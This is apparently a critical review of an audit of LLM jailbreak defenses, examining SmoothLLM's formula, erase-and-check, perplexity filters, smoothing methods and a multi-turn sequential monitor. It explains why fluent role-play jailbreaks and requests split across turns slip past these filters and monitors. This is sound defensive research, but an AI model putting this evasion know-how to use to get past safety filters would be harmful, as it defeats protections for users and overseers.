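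The erase-and-check results fit this explanation. Pratap and colleagues set the maximum deletion to 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, or up to 198 tokens on average, and the success rate stayed the same. All the shortened versions of each prompt also got the same label, which was "safe" in 84.28% of the records and "unsafe" in the rest. The researchers had predicted both results, but the two are not independent confirmations, because if deletion never changes the label, it can't change the success rate either.

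A weak filter would produce the same pattern. Every prompt in the collection was a jailbreak, yet in 84% of the records the filter apparently flagged no version of the prompt. A filter that detected fluent jailbreaks would have flagged the full prompts. The audit therefore doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the missing region and how much from the filter.

### A misprint in SmoothLLM's formula

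The audit's account of SmoothLLM is partly wrong. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on α, the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, and on k, the number of attack characters that must change before the attack fails. Pratap and colleagues call α the "escape probability", but in Robey and colleagues' definition, a high α means the defense works. Pratap and colleagues argue that α falls toward zero for fluent prompts because the attack text fills nearly the whole prompt and k exceeds M, the number of characters that SmoothLLM alters.

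If k exceeds M, α is zero, since SmoothLLM never changes enough characters to make the attack fail. This follows from the definition of k, although the formal theorem covers only cases where k is at most M. But α is larger when the attack text fills the prompt, because every altered character is then in the attack text. For a 168-character prompt with 16 swaps and k = 12, the attack fails on about 9% of the copies if the attack text is 95 characters long, and on nearly all of them if it fills the prompt.

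The error may come from a misprint that appears in both papers. If the attack text makes up L of the prompt's m characters, the chance that exactly i of the M altered characters fall inside it is

C(L, i) × C(m − L, M − i) / C(m, M)

Both papers misprint C(L, i) as C(M, i). When the attack text fills a prompt of ordinary length, the misprint makes α close to zero for any k. In the same case, the correct formula gives a chance of 1 that all M altered characters land in the attack text, so α depends only on how many changes the attack can survive.

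A fluent jailbreak therefore gets past SmoothLLM because its k is large, rather than because it is spread out. Its k is large because swapping some of the letters in a story rarely changes its meaning.

The formula also doesn't explain why SmoothLLM would make a model less safe. It assumes a prompt that already jailbreaks the undefended model, so at α = 0 the attack succeeds as before. It makes no prediction for prompts that the model refuses. Pratap and colleagues had predicted a success rate "at or above baseline", but the theory supports only a rate equal to baseline. They suggest that character noise weakens refusals in models whose safety training is borderline. If so, altering more characters should weaken those models' refusals further, but they did not test this.

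### Changes that the defenses could not have caused

Erase-and-check, as Kumar and colleagues published it, and a perplexity filter can only block a prompt or let it through unchanged, so neither can make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Yet five of the 11 increases occurred under these two defenses, including DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11%. Random variation in the models' answers, labeling errors or differences from the published methods must have caused these five increases.

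Another result suggests that the audit's version of erase-and-check differs from the published one. Pratap and colleagues report 91 successful jailbreaks among the records in which every shortened version was "unsafe". The published rule would have blocked all 91, because one flagged version is enough to block a prompt. The "unsafe" label may mean something other than a flag from the filter.

The perplexity results give a rough idea of how large such unexplained changes can be. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, but Phi-4's success rate was 11% in that test and 24% in the undefended one. According to the paper, a separate token-ratio rule filtered 803 records, which might explain a decrease but not the increases for Gemma and DeepSeek. With 100 prompts on each side, the significance test that Pratap and colleagues used for SmoothLLM gives p ≈ 0.016 for Phi-4's 13-point fall.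 Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, so it is weaker evidence of a real change than the fall, which the detector can't have caused.

Pratap and colleagues also didn't correct for 30 comparisons. A simple correction requires p to be below about 0.0017. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing meets that threshold, but Phi-4's rise under SmoothLLM doesn't. Their test also doesn't account for both conditions using the same prompts. A paired test of Phi-4's rise could give a p-value anywhere from about 0.08 to well below 0.001, depending on how many prompts changed outcome in each direction.

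The count of 11 increases makes the defenses look more harmful than they were. Four models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so the jailbreak success rate on them could only stay at zero or rise. Some prompts succeeded on Phi-4 and Granite without a defense, so only the results for these two models show whether a defense can stop a fluent jailbreak that works. Their rates rose in four combinations and fell in six.

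### Requests split across several turns

The four models that refused every single-turn prompt did worse in conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested the sixth defense, a sequential monitor, on 6,000 conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four turns. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42.10% of them. The rate ranged from 5.0% for OLMo to 75.7% for DeepSeek.

After each turn i, the monitor computes a number ℓᵢ that is positive if the turn looks more typical of a harmful conversation than of a harmless one. It then updates a running total,

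Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This is a pooling rule for turns instead of tokens, and statisticians have proved that it detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that ℓᵢ is positive on average once the attack begins. If every turn looks harmless, the total stays near zero.

The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms didn't help identify which attacks had worked. The developers of sequential monitors had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, but they hadn't specified how to combine evidence across turns, and Pratap and colleagues chose the rule used in the audit. The audit also didn't include an undefended run of the same conversations, so the 42.10% doesn't show whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks.

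### How the defenses' developers could reply

Alon and Kamfonas had already reported missing every human-written jailbreak in their test, as Pratap and colleagues acknowledge. Pratap and colleagues used a different detector, which compares tokens within a ten-token window, instead of the classifier trained on perplexity and length.

The developers of semantic smoothing have stronger grounds to dispute the audit, because its description mentions seven rewritten copies per prompt but not the training of the network that chooses the rewrites. A summary can also drop a fictional setting and keep the request, which counters Pratap and colleagues' argument that a rewrite preserving a prompt's meaning must preserve the attack. In the original adaptive tests, summaries alone cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 38%.

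Pratap and colleagues give a similar explanation for self-denoised smoothing, arguing that the model reconstructs the role-play when it fills the gaps in a role-play prompt. This could explain why the defense didn't help Phi-4, but the attack success rate on Granite fell by half with the same defense, the largest improvement in the audit. About 7% of the audit's runs with this defense ended in errors, too few to account for Granite's improvement if the errors were spread evenly over the models. Ji and colleagues had also found that the method helped against PAIR's fluent prompts.

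Robey and colleagues could cite their own tests, in which SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. They could also question the judge, since they had seen judges count complaints about garbled prompts as jailbreaks. The same mistake might account for part of Phi-4's rise. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be unreliable, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. The one prompt that Pratap and colleagues print in full sets up a role-play and asks only for a short acknowledgment, so it isn't clear what a harmful answer would be.

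These replies cast doubt on the audit's figures for individual defenses, but they don't extend the proofs to fluent prompts. Even in its developers' tests, semantic smoothing let through about a third of adaptive PAIR attacks on Vicuna.

The audit's attacker was also weak, copying public prompts without knowing which defense was in place. Developers may have trained some of the newer models on the same prompts, which would help explain the four perfect scores. The October 2025 re-test by Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but it is only indirect evidence because none of the twelve defenses it defeated downweights or randomly deletes tokens.
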